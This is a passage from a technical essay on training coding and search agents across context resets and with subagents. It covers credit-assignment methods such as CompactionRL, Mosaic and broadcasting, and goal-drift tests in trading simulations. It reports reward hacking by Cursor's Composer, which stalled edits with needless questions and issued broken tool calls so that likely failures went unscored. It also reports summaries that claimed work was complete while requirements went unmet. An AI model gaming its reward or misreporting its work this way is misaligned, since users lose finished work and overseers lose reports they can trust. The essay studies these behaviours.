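The same pattern appeared outside the dilemma. In a prediction test, the best guess for each of two random numbers was always 0, but guessing above 0.5 for one made the other easier to predict next time. Ordinary training led to guesses near 0, while population-based training often led to guesses above 0.5. On a simulated news site, population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy sooner, but it also sped up changes in readers' interests and in the mix of readers. Context swapping didn't help there, probably because the copies of the site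 had become different and each needed different recommendations.

### From one number to a language model

An agent whose policy is a single number cannot plan or care about tomorrow, so the experiments show which behavior training favors but not what goal a more capable agent would form under the same training. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between an incentive that exists, one that the training method lets a learner discover, and one that the learner acts on. A language model might act on an incentive that its own training never rewarded, for instance because it has often read that good engineers leave clear notes. It might also miss one that a simpler agent finds. In the simulated news site, population-based training caused more drift than ordinary training only among learners with an accuracy above 60%, which suggests that stronger learners are better at finding such incentives.

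The test is also hard to apply to a finished language model. Krueger and colleagues designed it for learning algorithms, which receive the payoffs as rewards. A language model would need the payoffs described in a prompt, and its answer could reflect the prompt or text about prisoner's dilemmas in its training data as much as anything it learned from rewards.

The situation does resemble work on a long project, though. A coding agent that leaves the code base in good order uses time and tokens to benefit the next session. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, measured how much the state of the code affects later sessions. They took 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks from real Python projects and ran each later task twice, once on the human developers' code and once on code with the agent's own earlier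 changes. Across 1,996 pairs, the agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own work. The gap was 14 points when the tests for earlier tasks also had to pass.

Most of that loss came from things the agent had already broken. Two thirds of the code bases that agents inherited from themselves already failed earlier tests. When the inherited code passed them all and the next task wasn't already solved, the agents did about as well as on the developers' code. An agent may therefore help its next session most by leaving working code, and much less by leaving tidy code.

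In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that agents usually did worse when building on agent-written code than on human code, even when the agent-written code passed the existing tests. They had agents rewrite missing functions, kept only the versions that passed, and gave an agent the next task on either that code or the human original. Agents scored up to 13.1 points lower on agent-written code, though in 4 of 16 comparisons they did as well or better. Standard measures of code complexity mostly failed to explain the difference, while changes in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors explained more of it. Whether such changes matter once the tests pass may depend on the models and on how thorough the tests are, and the two studies differ in both.

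### When training rewards the gift

Training can reward an agent for helping a later session only if something carries over from one session to the next. If every training episode starts with a fresh copy of the developers' code, no later episode benefits from an agent's tidying up. Information can carry over instead of files. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026), the environment resets after each episode, but the agent keeps the full transcript of its earlier attempts at the same task.

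Some of the later reward also has to count towards the earlier actions. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, built this into training on purpose, to make agents explore. Their agent gets up to three attempts at a task, such as a puzzle or an online purchase. The return for an action in the first attempt includes the rewards of later attempts, discounted by 0.6 per attempt. At that rate, a gift in the game of Krueger and colleagues would pay, since the threshold there is 0.5. Jiang and colleagues compared this with the same algorithm trained on separate attempts, using the same number of attempts per update:

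| Task | Separate attempts: solved at first try | Separate attempts: solved within three tries | Linked attempts: solved at first try | Linked attempts: solved within three tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzle) | 41.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | 52.0% | 55.1% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Webshop (online shopping) | 73.4% | 75.2% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

In MineSweeper and the shopping task, the agents with linked attempts did worse at first and much better by the third try. They seem to give up early reward for later reward, and they also tried more varied sequences of actions. But only some of their training attempts were first ones, so the lower starting scores may partly reflect less practice at first attempts. The note that the agent writes after a failed attempt is a clearer case of working for a later attempt, because it can't improve the one that is already over,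 and Jiang and colleagues train it on the reward of the next one. In Sokoban, agents solved 55.9% of puzzles with these notes and 34.8% when they kept only the record of past attempts.

*Learning to Remember* (2026) uses a similar reward for sessions that only store information. Each gets the average score of the later question-answering sessions in the same run, plus a smaller reward for using its tools correctly. This later reward may be a poor measure of any single contribution to future sessions. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026), on training a model to write long-term memories, points out that a long interaction may contain hundreds of useful facts and only a few questions about them. Storing a fact that nobody asks about brings no reward, and a wrong answer doesn't show whether the writer left the fact out or the reader overlooked it. The training therefore adds questions that target common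 memory failures. A coding agent's careful error handling could likewise go unrewarded in a year when no customer triggers the error.

Selection among whole runs can reward the gift even if each session's reward ignores it. Suppose a developer trains twenty copies of an agent, each in its own online shop, and rewards every bug fix separately, which favors closing tickets. If the developer then keeps the copy whose shop did best over the year, that selection favors looking after the shop. Carlsmith thinks such outer loops may shape a model much more weakly than gradient descent, which adjusts the model step by step. He thinks the effect is even weaker when researchers try many training methods and keep the best. Researchers have since applied population-based methods to language models, as in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026). Selection can also act on an agent's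 notes and tools and leave the model unchanged. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) envisions agents that revise their own memories and skills during ordinary work, with results on later tasks showing which changes to keep.

A developer can also prevent the gift by accident. If each session's reward depends only on its own ticket, policy-gradient training gives the model no incentive to leave a good hand-off, even if the next session runs the same model on the same files. The toy agent was likewise trained on each day's reward alone, and it learned to take rather than give.

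## Coding agents trained across context resets

Some developers of coding agents give the reward only at the end of the whole task, however many sessions it takes, so training can reward good hand-offs between sessions. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, July 2026) describes one such method.

The Chinese company Z.ai used this method to train GLM-5.2, a model with 750 billion parameters whose weights anyone can download. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a news item about GLM-5.2, lists the training data and methods specific to that model as undisclosed. The detailed evidence comes from two smaller models, GLM-4.7-Flash (30 billion parameters) and GLM-4.5-Air (106 billion).

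### One task in up to four sessions

Each training run starts with a coding task, such as fixing a bug. GLM-4.7-Flash works in a context window of 64,000 tokens and GLM-4.5-Air in one of 80,000. When fewer than 10,240 tokens are left, the software that runs the agent adds a fixed request for a summary of the user's goal, the files the agent examined or changed, the errors and how it dealt with them, the pending tasks and a possible next step. The summary is meant to let "the next model" continue without reading any other files.

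The software then clears the context and starts a new session with the system prompt, the summary and an exact copy of the last two exchanges with the tools. This can happen up to three times, so one task can span up to four sessions.

These resets cut the run into segments, some containing ordinary work and others only a summary. Every segment gets the same reward, based on whether the task was solved at the end. Li and colleagues give no separate reward for good summaries, because a hand-designed measure may miss details that the next session needs. Writing a careful summary would count as giving in the day-by-day game of Krueger and colleagues, since it uses up tokens now and helps only later. In this training, the summary's tokens receive the reward for that later help.

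### How much credit an early segment gets

A single reward at the end of a long run doesn't show which steps earned it. Li and colleagues use a second model, called a critic, that reads the context at each token and predicts the final reward. If the prediction rises after a token, that token probably helped. Each token's training signal, its advantage, adds up the changes in the prediction from that point on:

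A = δ₀ + (γλ)δ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

δ₀ is the change that follows the token, δ₁ is the change one token later, and so on. At the end of the run, the actual reward replaces the next prediction. γ is the discount rate, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly later changes lose weight.

To process segments in parallel, the method computes this sum for each segment separately and places the final reward at the end of every segment. For an early segment, that makes the result of the whole task appear to follow immediately after the reset, so actions taken several sessions before the end get too much credit. Li and colleagues correct for this by multiplying every advantage in a segment by

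(γλ)^N

where *N* is the number of trained tokens that come after the segment in the same run. Only tokens written by the model count. CompactionRL builds on SAO, a method from the same research group, and Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, explain why SAO skips tool output when it calculates advantages: the model doesn't produce that text, and including it adds noise.

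Suppose a run contains 90,000 trained tokens and two resets cut it into three equal parts, leaving aside the short summaries. Then 60,000 tokens follow the first part. Li and colleagues set γ to 1 and λ to 1 − 1/(1.5 *l*), where *l* is the "response length". If *l* is the length of the whole run, λ is 1 − 1/135,000, and the factor for the first part is

(1 − 1/135,000)^60,000 ≈ 0.64

Suppose a solved task gets a reward of 1 and a failed one 0, and the critic predicts 0.6 at the last token of the first part. If the agent goes on to solve the task, that token's advantage is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 before the correction and about 0.26 after it. If the agent fails, the advantage is −0.6 before and about −0.38 after. Either way, a result from two sessions later changes how the model will behave in the first session.

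The factor depends heavily on what *l* means, and Li and colleagues don't define it further. They took the formula from *VAPO* (2025), a training method for models that reason at length, where *l* is the length of the whole output and there are no resets. In a run with resets, a "response" could be the entire run, one segment or a single turn, which CompactionRL limits to 10,240 tokens. The three readings give very different factors:

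| Meaning of *l* | First part (60,000 tokens follow) | Second part (30,000 follow) | Last part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run (90,000 tokens) | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1 |
| One segment (30,000 tokens) | 0.26 | 0.51 | 1 |
| One turn (10,240 tokens) | 0.02 | 0.14 | 1 |

*l* is most plausibly the length of the whole run. A summary is both a segment and a single turn, so under the other two readings *l* would be the summary's own length. For a summary of 1,000 tokens with 60,000 tokens after it, the factor would then be practically zero, and training could hardly affect the summary. But GLM-4.5-Air's summaries grew longer and more detailed during training, whereas they became shorter in a version that left summary tokens out of the training.

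If *l* is the length of the whole run, the factor for a segment is about e^(−*f*/1.5), where *f* is the fraction of the trained tokens that come after it. The factor is 1 for the last segment and about 0.51 for work at the very start, however long the run is. *VAPO* adapts λ to the length so that the reward reaches further back in longer runs. With a fixed λ of 0.95, a reward 100 tokens away counts for only about 0.006 of its value, so early tokens are trained almost entirely on the critic's estimates.

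Li and colleagues call their correction an approximation. An exact calculation would reduce the weight of the distant result but count nearby changes in the critic's prediction in full, while the approximation reduces both. For example, if the agent finds the faulty file early in a long run and the critic's prediction jumps, the exact calculation would credit the whole jump to the token that caused it. With the figures from the earlier example, CompactionRL would credit 64% of it.

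### What changed when summaries earned reward

A single summary can make a large difference. Li and colleagues had GLM-4.7-Flash work on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source software, and changed only the model that wrote the summaries. The average run had only about one reset. The agent solved 49.0% of the tasks with summaries from Qwen3-30B-A3B, 50.5% with its own, and 55.5% with those of the stronger Qwen3.5-27B.

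They then compared several kinds of training, always testing the agents with resets. The second benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, consists of tasks that an agent carries out on a computer's command line:

| Training | GLM-4.7-Flash: SWE-bench Verified | GLM-4.7-Flash: Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GLM-4.5-Air: SWE-bench Verified | GLM-4.5-Air: Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 50.5% | 13.5% | 59.8% | 21.3% |
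| Without resets | 48.2% | 12.4% | 62.5% | 23.6% |
| With resets, summaries not trained | 54.5% | 12.4% | 64.5% | 21.7% |
| With resets, summaries trained | 56.0% | 20.2% | 66.4% | 26.2% |

Training the summaries helped most on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where it raised the smaller model's score by 7.8 points and the larger one's by 4.5. On SWE-bench Verified, it added less than 2 points for either model, close to the variation between repeated tests. Most of the gain on that benchmark came from practice at working from a summary.

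Removing the credit correction also lowered GLM-4.5-Air's scores by 3 to 4 points, to 63.0% of tasks solved on SWE-bench and 22.5% on Terminal-Bench. Scores were lower still, at 60.0% and 21.3%, when the method gave equal weight to every segment, however short, instead of every token. That was about where the model had started.

Li and colleagues also had another AI model, Claude Opus 5, grade summaries from 79 tasks on a scale from 0 to 5. CompactionRL's summaries averaged 3.52, compared with 3.30 for a model trained without resets. The gap is small (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.42), but 11.9% of CompactionRL's scores were between 0 and 2, compared with 22.2% for the other model.

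One pair of runs shows how a poor hand-off between sessions can make a run fail. The summary from the model trained without resets listed an old database failure as the current state of the tests, although a later test had succeeded. The next session kept debugging a problem that no longer existed, and the run failed. The summary from the model trained with CompactionRL listed which attempts to write a file had failed and how they had corrupted the source code, and the next session repaired the file and finished the task.

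These gains didn't carry over fully to work without resets. With a single window of 160,000 tokens, the version of GLM-4.5-Air trained with CompactionRL solved 61.8% of the SWE-bench tasks, down from 66.4% with resets. A version trained in the long window solved 64.0%. The agent seems to have learned, at least in part, a skill specific to working with resets, and there is little sign of a general improvement in how it handles long projects.

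### Other ways to share out the reward

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, shares the reward more simply. Cassano and Rush's *Training Composer for longer horizons* describes how the company trains its own coding model, Composer. When Composer reaches a fixed number of tokens, it is asked for a summary, thinks about what to keep and writes one. It then continues from the summary and some stored details, such as its plan, the remaining tasks and the number of earlier summaries. Every token it writes in this chain of sessions receives the final reward, regardless of how far the token is from the end. Training therefore makes the summaries in a successful run more likely, including bad ones that happened not to prevent success.

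Cassano and Rush compared this with a carefully written summary prompt several thousand tokens long. The trained model needed little more than a request to summarize the conversation. Its summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens, versus more than 5,000 with the long prompt, and errors caused by compaction fell by half.

In one test, an early version of Composer took 170 turns to get the video game Doom running on a simulated processor. One summary condensed more than 100,000 tokens to about 1,000. It listed what was still broken for "the next assistant" and warned that one of the agent's own changes to the simulator's memory could hide bugs. Such a warning would be useful to a developer taking over the work, but it also helps the same run succeed, so it doesn't reveal whether the model cares about anything beyond that run.

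*AutoCompact* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2026) also gives every token in a run equal credit for the outcome, but its agent decides when to compact. The base model hardly ever compacted before its window was full, even when the prompt gave rules for doing so. Zhang and colleagues therefore first trained it on 1,052 runs in which another AI model had corrected badly timed compactions, poor summaries and false starts after a reset. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model only for solving the task. The base model solved 30.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, the model trained on corrected runs 32.2%, and the final model 39.6%. The agent never filled its 256,000-token window in these tests, so it was compacting by choice. The trained model solved fewer tasks when its requests to compact were ignored.

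In *Traverse*, Ma, Aster and colleagues (2026) gave a web-search agent of the same name a memory tool for writing a note and clearing its context. After training to imitate runs by a stronger model, the agent scored 60.4 on 185 difficult research questions. Reinforcement learning that gave every segment of a run equal credit for the outcome then lowered the score to 51.7. The agent used the memory tool later and later until it hardly used it at all, and many more runs ended because the context overflowed.

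Ma and colleagues suspected two causes. First, a run may succeed only because its last reset cleared away misleading evidence, or fail because of one bad decision at the end, so giving every segment the run's outcome rewards or punishes many steps that had little to do with it. Second, each segment is a separate training example, so a run with several resets counts several times. Weighting the segments so that every run counted once raised the score only to 57.8. Training on only the last segment of each run raised it to 65.2.

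This method never directly rewards a memory note, because it rewards only the last segment, where the agent doesn't write one. When that segment ends in a wrong answer, training makes that answer less likely and the alternatives more likely, including writing a note and searching further. Ma and colleagues rely on this indirect pressure to teach the agent when to clear its context. But the pressure doesn't favor notes that help the next segment over notes that don't. The agent's ability to write useful notes comes mainly from the runs it imitated earlier. For the notes, the incentivized episode in this phase of training ends at the reset, as it ended each day for the REINFORCE agents of Krueger and colleagues.

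It is unclear why equal credit failed in Traverse but succeeded in AutoCompact and Composer. One possible reason is that AutoCompact averages its training signal over tokens, whereas Traverse's failed version averaged over segments. Run length may also matter, because the outcome of a longer run is weaker evidence about any one step. Zhang and colleagues capped their runs at 50 steps and 32,000 tokens during training, while Traverse allowed up to 512 turns. The evidence from CompactionRL is also mixed. A version with equal credit for all segments, based on an earlier method called SUPO, scored 61.8% on SWE-bench Verified and 21.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, at most 2 points better than no training and 4 to 5 points worse than the version with a critic.

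*RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) keeps the shared outcome and adds a signal for each compaction. The idea is that a good summary should lead the agent to act as it would have with the full history. After each reset, the method compares how likely the model was to write each token given the summary with how likely it would have been given the full history. For example, the agent might have had a 90% chance of opening a certain file next with the full history, but only a 30% chance with the summary. Differences like this lower the reward for the summary and push the agent's later actions towards what it would have done with the full history.

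In tests with a small model and a 32,000-token context window, this raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 46.8% to 51.1%, and on a set of web research questions from 58.2% to 62.8%. Most of the improvement required both parts of the signal. Using only the reward for summaries raised the coding score by about 1 point and lowered the research score by 1.5 points.

RECAP's extra signal has a shorter horizon than the task reward. It covers the agent's behavior only until the next compaction or the end of the run, so it rewards a summary for what happens in the next session. It also treats the agent's behavior with the full history as the standard, so a summary that passes on a mistaken plan can score well, and only the task reward penalizes it. Zhang and colleagues found gains from discarding old material, which suggests that the full history isn't always the best guide. In RECAP's tests,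 however, an agent trained and tested with a 128,000-token window and no resets did better on both benchmarks, with 55.5% and 63.8%, so the standard was reasonable there.

### Code that Composer did not write

Composer also shows what happens when the reward covers only part of an agent's work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains the model on real users' reactions as well as on simulated tasks. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model and releases the new version, as often as every five hours. Part of the reward depends on Composer's edits to the user's code.

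At one point, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because a bad edit could lower its reward and not writing code could not. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward kept it from asking more and more questions, and the rate of edits fell steeply. Cursor's staff noticed this in their monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues don't give the formula, but a simple version shows the incentive. Suppose the reward is 1 for a good edit, −1 for a bad one, and 0 for a question. An edit with a 40% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so asking is better. If the user's answer would raise the chance to 80%, the next edit would have an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and a reward for the whole task would favor asking because it leads to a better edit. But a reward calculated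 separately for each response favors asking even when the answer won't help. In the web shop, an agent trained this way might ask a fifth question about the login bug while customers remained locked out.

Something similar happened at Cursor, which at first discarded training examples in which Composer had issued an invalid tool call. Composer learned to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then weren't penalized. Cursor fixed this by including the examples as failures. In both cases, the agent increased its reward by shifting a likely failure to where it wouldn't be scored. This doesn't require the model to plan, since training reinforces whatever happens to avoid a penalty.

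*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) mentions that Cursor penalizes its agent for creating to-do items and leaving them undone. The agent can avoid the penalty by finishing the items or by writing fewer of them down. Writing fewer down would make the list less useful to a later session. The report doesn't say which happened.

Most users react to an edit within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect that agents will work for several hours between messages, so users will judge finished work rather than single edits. This feedback would come less often but cover more of what matters to the user. It would also remove much of the advantage of putting work off, because a response that consists only of questions is plainly unfinished.

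### When the task is over

In CompactionRL and in Composer's training on simulated tasks, a context reset does not end the incentivized episode. Training therefore penalizes a model if the summary it writes in its first session hurts its work in the fourth. Some training exercises for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, took days to complete, according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE.

The reward still ends with the task, so an agent that leaves confusing code behind is not penalized unless the reward depends on the state of the code. Composer's does to some extent, since it also depends on how concise the code is and whether it follows good engineering practice. These criteria give a rough estimate of the value of the code the agent leaves behind, but Cursor's developers chose them in advance, and they don't depend on what happens to the code afterwards.

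As with the login ticket, careful work doesn't show which goal the agent has learned. The instructions for the summary include a request for pending tasks and a statement that another model will continue the work, so even an agent with no interest in the next session might write a good summary simply because it follows instructions well.

Some of the summaries that Li and colleagues examined suggest that the agent's idea of success was narrower than the user's. A common fault was declaring the work complete because the tests had passed, even though the code still violated an explicit requirement of the task. An agent that had learned to aim for passing tests could write such a summary, but so could one that had overlooked the requirement.

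A more informative test would change what the summary is for. After a trained agent finishes a bug fix, researchers could ask it for a short note, either for a colleague who will maintain the code next month or for an archive that nobody reads, without a detailed list of what to include. Training never rewarded the agent for anything that happens next month, so extra care in the note for the colleague would have to come from something else, such as the wording of the request or a habit of writing for a successor. CompactionRL's experiments measured only summaries that the same run went on to use.

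## Search agents that hand subtasks to subagents

In CompactionRL's coding runs, sessions followed one another, but a search agent can also work on several parts of a question at once by handing them to subagents. *Mosaic* describes such a system and a way to train it. The main agent gets a question that requires a long web search. It can search, open pages, or start one to three subagents, and it can start new ones up to ten times. Each subagent begins with an empty context and an assigned task, searches on its own, and returns a short result. The main agent waits for all of them, reads the results, and continues until it has an answer.

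Suppose the main agent has to name the engineer who worked on both a certain bridge and a certain lighthouse. It might send one subagent to find out who built the bridge and another to find out who built the lighthouse. Each subagent can finish its task without knowing what the names are for. But the reward depends on whether the main agent names the right engineer.

### One result for every session

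During training, the agent tries each question eight times, and a second AI model marks each final answer right (1) or wrong (0). A run's advantage compares its reward with those of all eight runs:

A_run = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of the eight runs are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct run gets +1.73 and each incorrect one gets −0.58.

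The simplest way to train a run with many sessions is broadcasting, which gives every session the whole run's advantage, as in Composer and AutoCompact. Broadcasting rewards subagents for the project's result, but it treats good and bad subagents alike. *From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a successful run can contain a misleading report that the main agent saw through, and a failed run can contain a good report that it overlooked. Broadcasting then encourages the misleading report and discourages the good one. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) adds that, after a success, it is hard to know whether the subagent helped or the main agent would have succeeded without it.

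Wu and colleagues compared three ways of training a model with 124 billion parameters that had already learned from example runs. They tested it on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, and had another AI model label each subagent's report as helpful, neutral or harmful:

| Training | Correct answers | Helpful reports | Harmful reports |
|---|---|---|---|
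| Example runs only | 72.50% | 27.11% | 12.89% |
| Main agent only, subagents fixed | 70.39% | 27.42% | 11.21% |
| All agents, broadcasting | 71.00% | 21.15% | 13.84% |
| All agents, credit filtered by label | 73.49% | 31.52% | 9.87% |

After broadcasting, the subagents wrote fewer helpful reports, and the system answered slightly fewer questions. The paper's method, in the last row, uses the labels as a filter. A helpful report gets the run's advantage if that advantage is positive, and zero otherwise. A harmful report gets the advantage only if it is negative, and zero otherwise. A neutral report gets the advantage unchanged. The labels measure a report's value to the research, so a subagent that completes its assignment but finds nothing useful gets a neutral label.

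The gains in accuracy are small, and a score on 1,266 questions can easily move by a point or so by chance. The differences between the reports are larger, but the same AI judge filtered the credit in training and produced the labels in the test, so the subagents may partly have learned to satisfy that judge.

### How much a session helps

*Mosaic* keeps the run's advantage and adds a second signal that differs from session to session. The training program takes the context before and after each session, appends the correct answer, and computes how likely the model would have been to write it. The score is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. It is 0 if the model was certain to write the answer, and it falls further below 0 the less likely the answer was. A session's gain is the difference:

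gain = score after the session − score before it

For a subagent, both scores come from the main agent's context, one just before the main agent delegates the task and one just after the report comes back. The gain therefore reflects how much the report helped the main agent, regardless of how well the subagent searched.

Sessions that write summaries tend to have lower gains than sessions that gather evidence. The method therefore compares each session only with sessions of the same type from the eight runs on the same question:

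A_session = A_run + 0.1 × (gain − mean gain) / (standard deviation of gains)

The last session of a run gets only the run's advantage, because its end state contains the final answer, which would distort the score.

In an example with invented numbers, two of eight runs on the question about the engineer succeed, and the subagents' sessions have a mean gain of 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.8. In one failed run, a subagent finds the right name, but the main agent ignores it. In one successful run, a subagent names the wrong engineer, but the main agent notices the mistake.

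| | Useful report, failed run | Misleading report, successful run |
|---|---|---|
| Score before | −4.0 | −2.0 |
| Score after | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Gain | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Normalized gain | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Run's advantage | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| Session's advantage | −0.43 | +1.63 |

The useful report raises the chance of the correct answer from roughly 2% to 8% per token, yet training still makes the session that produced it less likely. The misleading session still becomes more likely, though slightly less than under broadcasting. Giving the gain more weight would not reverse either result, because the method discards any correction that would change the sign of the run's advantage, so a session in a failed run never gets a positive advantage. The filter of Wu and colleagues has the same limit, since a helpful report in a failed run gets zero.

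The gain is also a rough measure. The main agent receives the results of subagents it started together in a single message, so they would apparently share one gain even if only one of them found anything. A report could also receive a gain without being good research, because a model is more likely to write a name it has just read. For example, a list of twenty engineers that happens to include the right one might raise the score. Wu and colleagues told their judge to label such lists neutral, along with reports that give the correct answer without evidence.

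*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) combines a shared reward for a correct answer with separate rewards for each agent's contribution and how it used tools. It calculates the contributions with Shapley values, a formula from game theory that divides a joint payoff according to how much each participant adds.

### Results on BrowseComp

The experiments in *Mosaic* used a model with 4 billion parameters. In one set, the agent worked alone and compacted its context when it ran out of room. In the other, it could use subagents but could not compact.

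| Training | Compaction: correct | Subagents: correct | Compaction: sessions per run | Subagents: sessions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.80% | 21.64% | 1.70 | 2.98 |
| On single sessions | 34.68% | 31.91% | 1.24 | 2.09 |
| Broadcasting | 35.31% | 31.44% | 3.17 | 4.43 |
| Mosaic | 38.86% | 32.46% | 2.35 | 3.77 |

With compaction, Mosaic answered 45 more questions than broadcasting and used fewer sessions. Part of the reduction in sessions comes from a separate rule. Among the successful runs on a question, the rule gives up to 20% more advantage to those with fewer sessions. Among the failed runs, it reduces the penalty by up to 20% for those with more sessions.

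With subagents, Mosaic answered 13 more questions than broadcasting and 7 more than a model that had never trained with subagents. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. *Mosaic* suggests that the gain works less well for subagents because one report can influence several later sessions, so the change right after it arrives may differ from what it eventually contributes.

In the subagent runs, the share of sessions with a positive gain was 27% before training, 41% after broadcasting and 51% after Mosaic. So broadcasting made sessions more useful here, although it made reports worse in Wu and colleagues' tests. Their model was much larger and had already learned from example runs, so badly assigned credit may have harmed it more.

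### Whether a subagent paid this way has a bounded goal

The gain works much like the exit values in Dietterich's maze, but the training program computes it from the model's own probabilities instead of a programmer setting it by hand.

If a subagent were rewarded only for its gain, nothing that happened after its report, such as the main agent losing or misusing it, could change the reward. In Carlsmith's terms, the incentivized episode would end when the subagent reported. A goal that fits this reward is "leave the main agent better able to answer the question". This goal is complete once the report is in, and it gives the subagent no reason to keep running or to gather resources for later.

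Such a goal is still broader than the assignment. A subagent could compile a perfect list of the bridge's builders and receive no reward because the main agent already had the list. The reward is fixed when the session ends, but its size depends on the project. A completion goal can therefore have a short time horizon and still be about the whole project.

In the actual training, most of a subagent's reward comes from the run's advantage, which depends on what the main agent does after the subagent finishes. The incentivized episode is therefore the whole run, up to the final answer. A subagent would get no reward for keeping a well-organized list of sources for the next question, and would lose a little reward if doing so led to extra sessions.

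The goal the subagent learns is harder to determine. Suppose two bridges share a name and the main agent asks who built the wrong one. A subagent that wants only to complete its assignment would list that bridge's builders, while one that wants the larger question answered might add that another bridge has the same name. In ordinary runs, where the main agent asks for the right thing, these two subagents would be as hard to tell apart as the two agents with the login ticket.

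Training only the main agent avoids this question, because the main agent learns what to ask for while the subagents keep whatever goals they had. Wu and colleagues note that the developers of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, trained it this way. If the developers later use the trained model in both roles, though, the subagents will also have changed.

### What each session reads

A subagent can also learn about the project from its prompt. In *Mosaic*, different sessions get very different amounts of information:

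| Session | What it reads | Its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Summary writer | The original question and a record of the session so far | Summarize the work so that another session can continue, and do not answer the question |
| Next session after a summary | The original question and the summary | Continue the research and do not start again |
| Subagent | Its assigned task | "Complete only the assigned task below" and return the result to the main agent |

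After a compaction, the new session takes over the whole project, while a subagent gets only a subtask. The subagent learns that a main search agent created it, which hints that the subtask serves something larger, but it sees the original question only if the main agent includes it. Without the question, it cannot aim at the final answer, though training could still strengthen habits that help with most questions, such as naming sources or mentioning doubts. Wu and colleagues' subagents get more context, because the main agent's instructions include the relevant evidence and the requirements still to be met.

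*OneDayAgent*, which shows the agent the original request in every subtask, combines the two approaches. It splits a request into at most six subtasks. Later subtasks receive the answers and files from earlier ones but not the steps that led to them. When the context is 90% full, the system replaces older steps with a summary but keeps the original request and the last three rounds of work word for word. After the last subtask, a checker compares the finished product with the original request and sends any defects back for repair. In one test, the subtask that should have edited a user's slide presentation failed. The checker detected that the file was missing, and the repair stage produced it.

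On 104 everyday tasks, the system scored 0.771 out of 1 with neither subtasks nor the final check, 0.804 with either one alone, and 0.821 with both. The check added about 2 minutes per task, while splitting the work added more than 10 minutes. A final check against the request can therefore catch some of what the subtasks missed, so not every subtask has to account for the whole project. None of these tests removed the original request from the subtasks' prompts, so it is unclear how much the agent used it.

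### A temporary goal in a trading simulation

An agent can also pursue its subtask's goal at the expense of the project's. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this goal drift and gives the example of an agent that checks other agents' answers. If the checker puts too much weight on accepting only answers that are beyond doubt, the team may never finish.

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues tested whether agents could drop a temporary goal at the right time. Each agent managed a simulated stock portfolio, quarter by quarter. Its system prompt gave it the goal of minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. But the agent first had to maximize profits until the fund reached a certain size, such as $5 billion, because the money would help it pursue the main goal later. The researchers arranged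 for the fund to reach that size after a set number of quarters, then watched the agent for ten more.

So making profits was a completion goal inside a longer project, and the agent should have stopped pursuing it at $5 billion. To measure drift, Arike and colleagues compared each agent with the same model pursuing only the emissions goal from the start. If an agent put 60% of its budget into low-emission stocks and the comparison agent put in 80% of its own, the drift score was 0.2. A second score measured how many of the old, profitable stocks the agent failed to sell.

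Of the four models, all from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. It never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, and even after 64 quarters of profit-seeking, which took up over 90,000 tokens, it kept only a few stocks it should have sold. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. The models generally did worse at selling old stocks than at buying the right new ones, so the temporary goal persisted mostly through their failure to sell.

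Most agents drifted much less when Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, so the length of the context was not the main cause of the drift. When the researchers replaced the agents' earlier replies with nonsense, the agents drifted more as the nonsense accumulated. The agents seem to have copied the behavior in their own history, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

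Newer models keep a prompted goal better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the simulation with models from 2025. For 30 quarters, news reports and emails from stakeholders urged the agents to abandon their goal, but none drifted beyond minor fluctuations. In the version with a temporary goal, the agents also recognized when that goal had ended. Most then returned to the main goal with little drift, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B did not.

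Many of these models failed when they took over from a weaker agent. Menon and colleagues had GPT-4o mini run the portfolio first, including ten quarters in which it should have returned to the main goal. They then gave the portfolio and the full history to a newer model. When the temporary phase had lasted 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the portfolio within the next ten quarters. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the stocks that GPT-4o mini should have sold.

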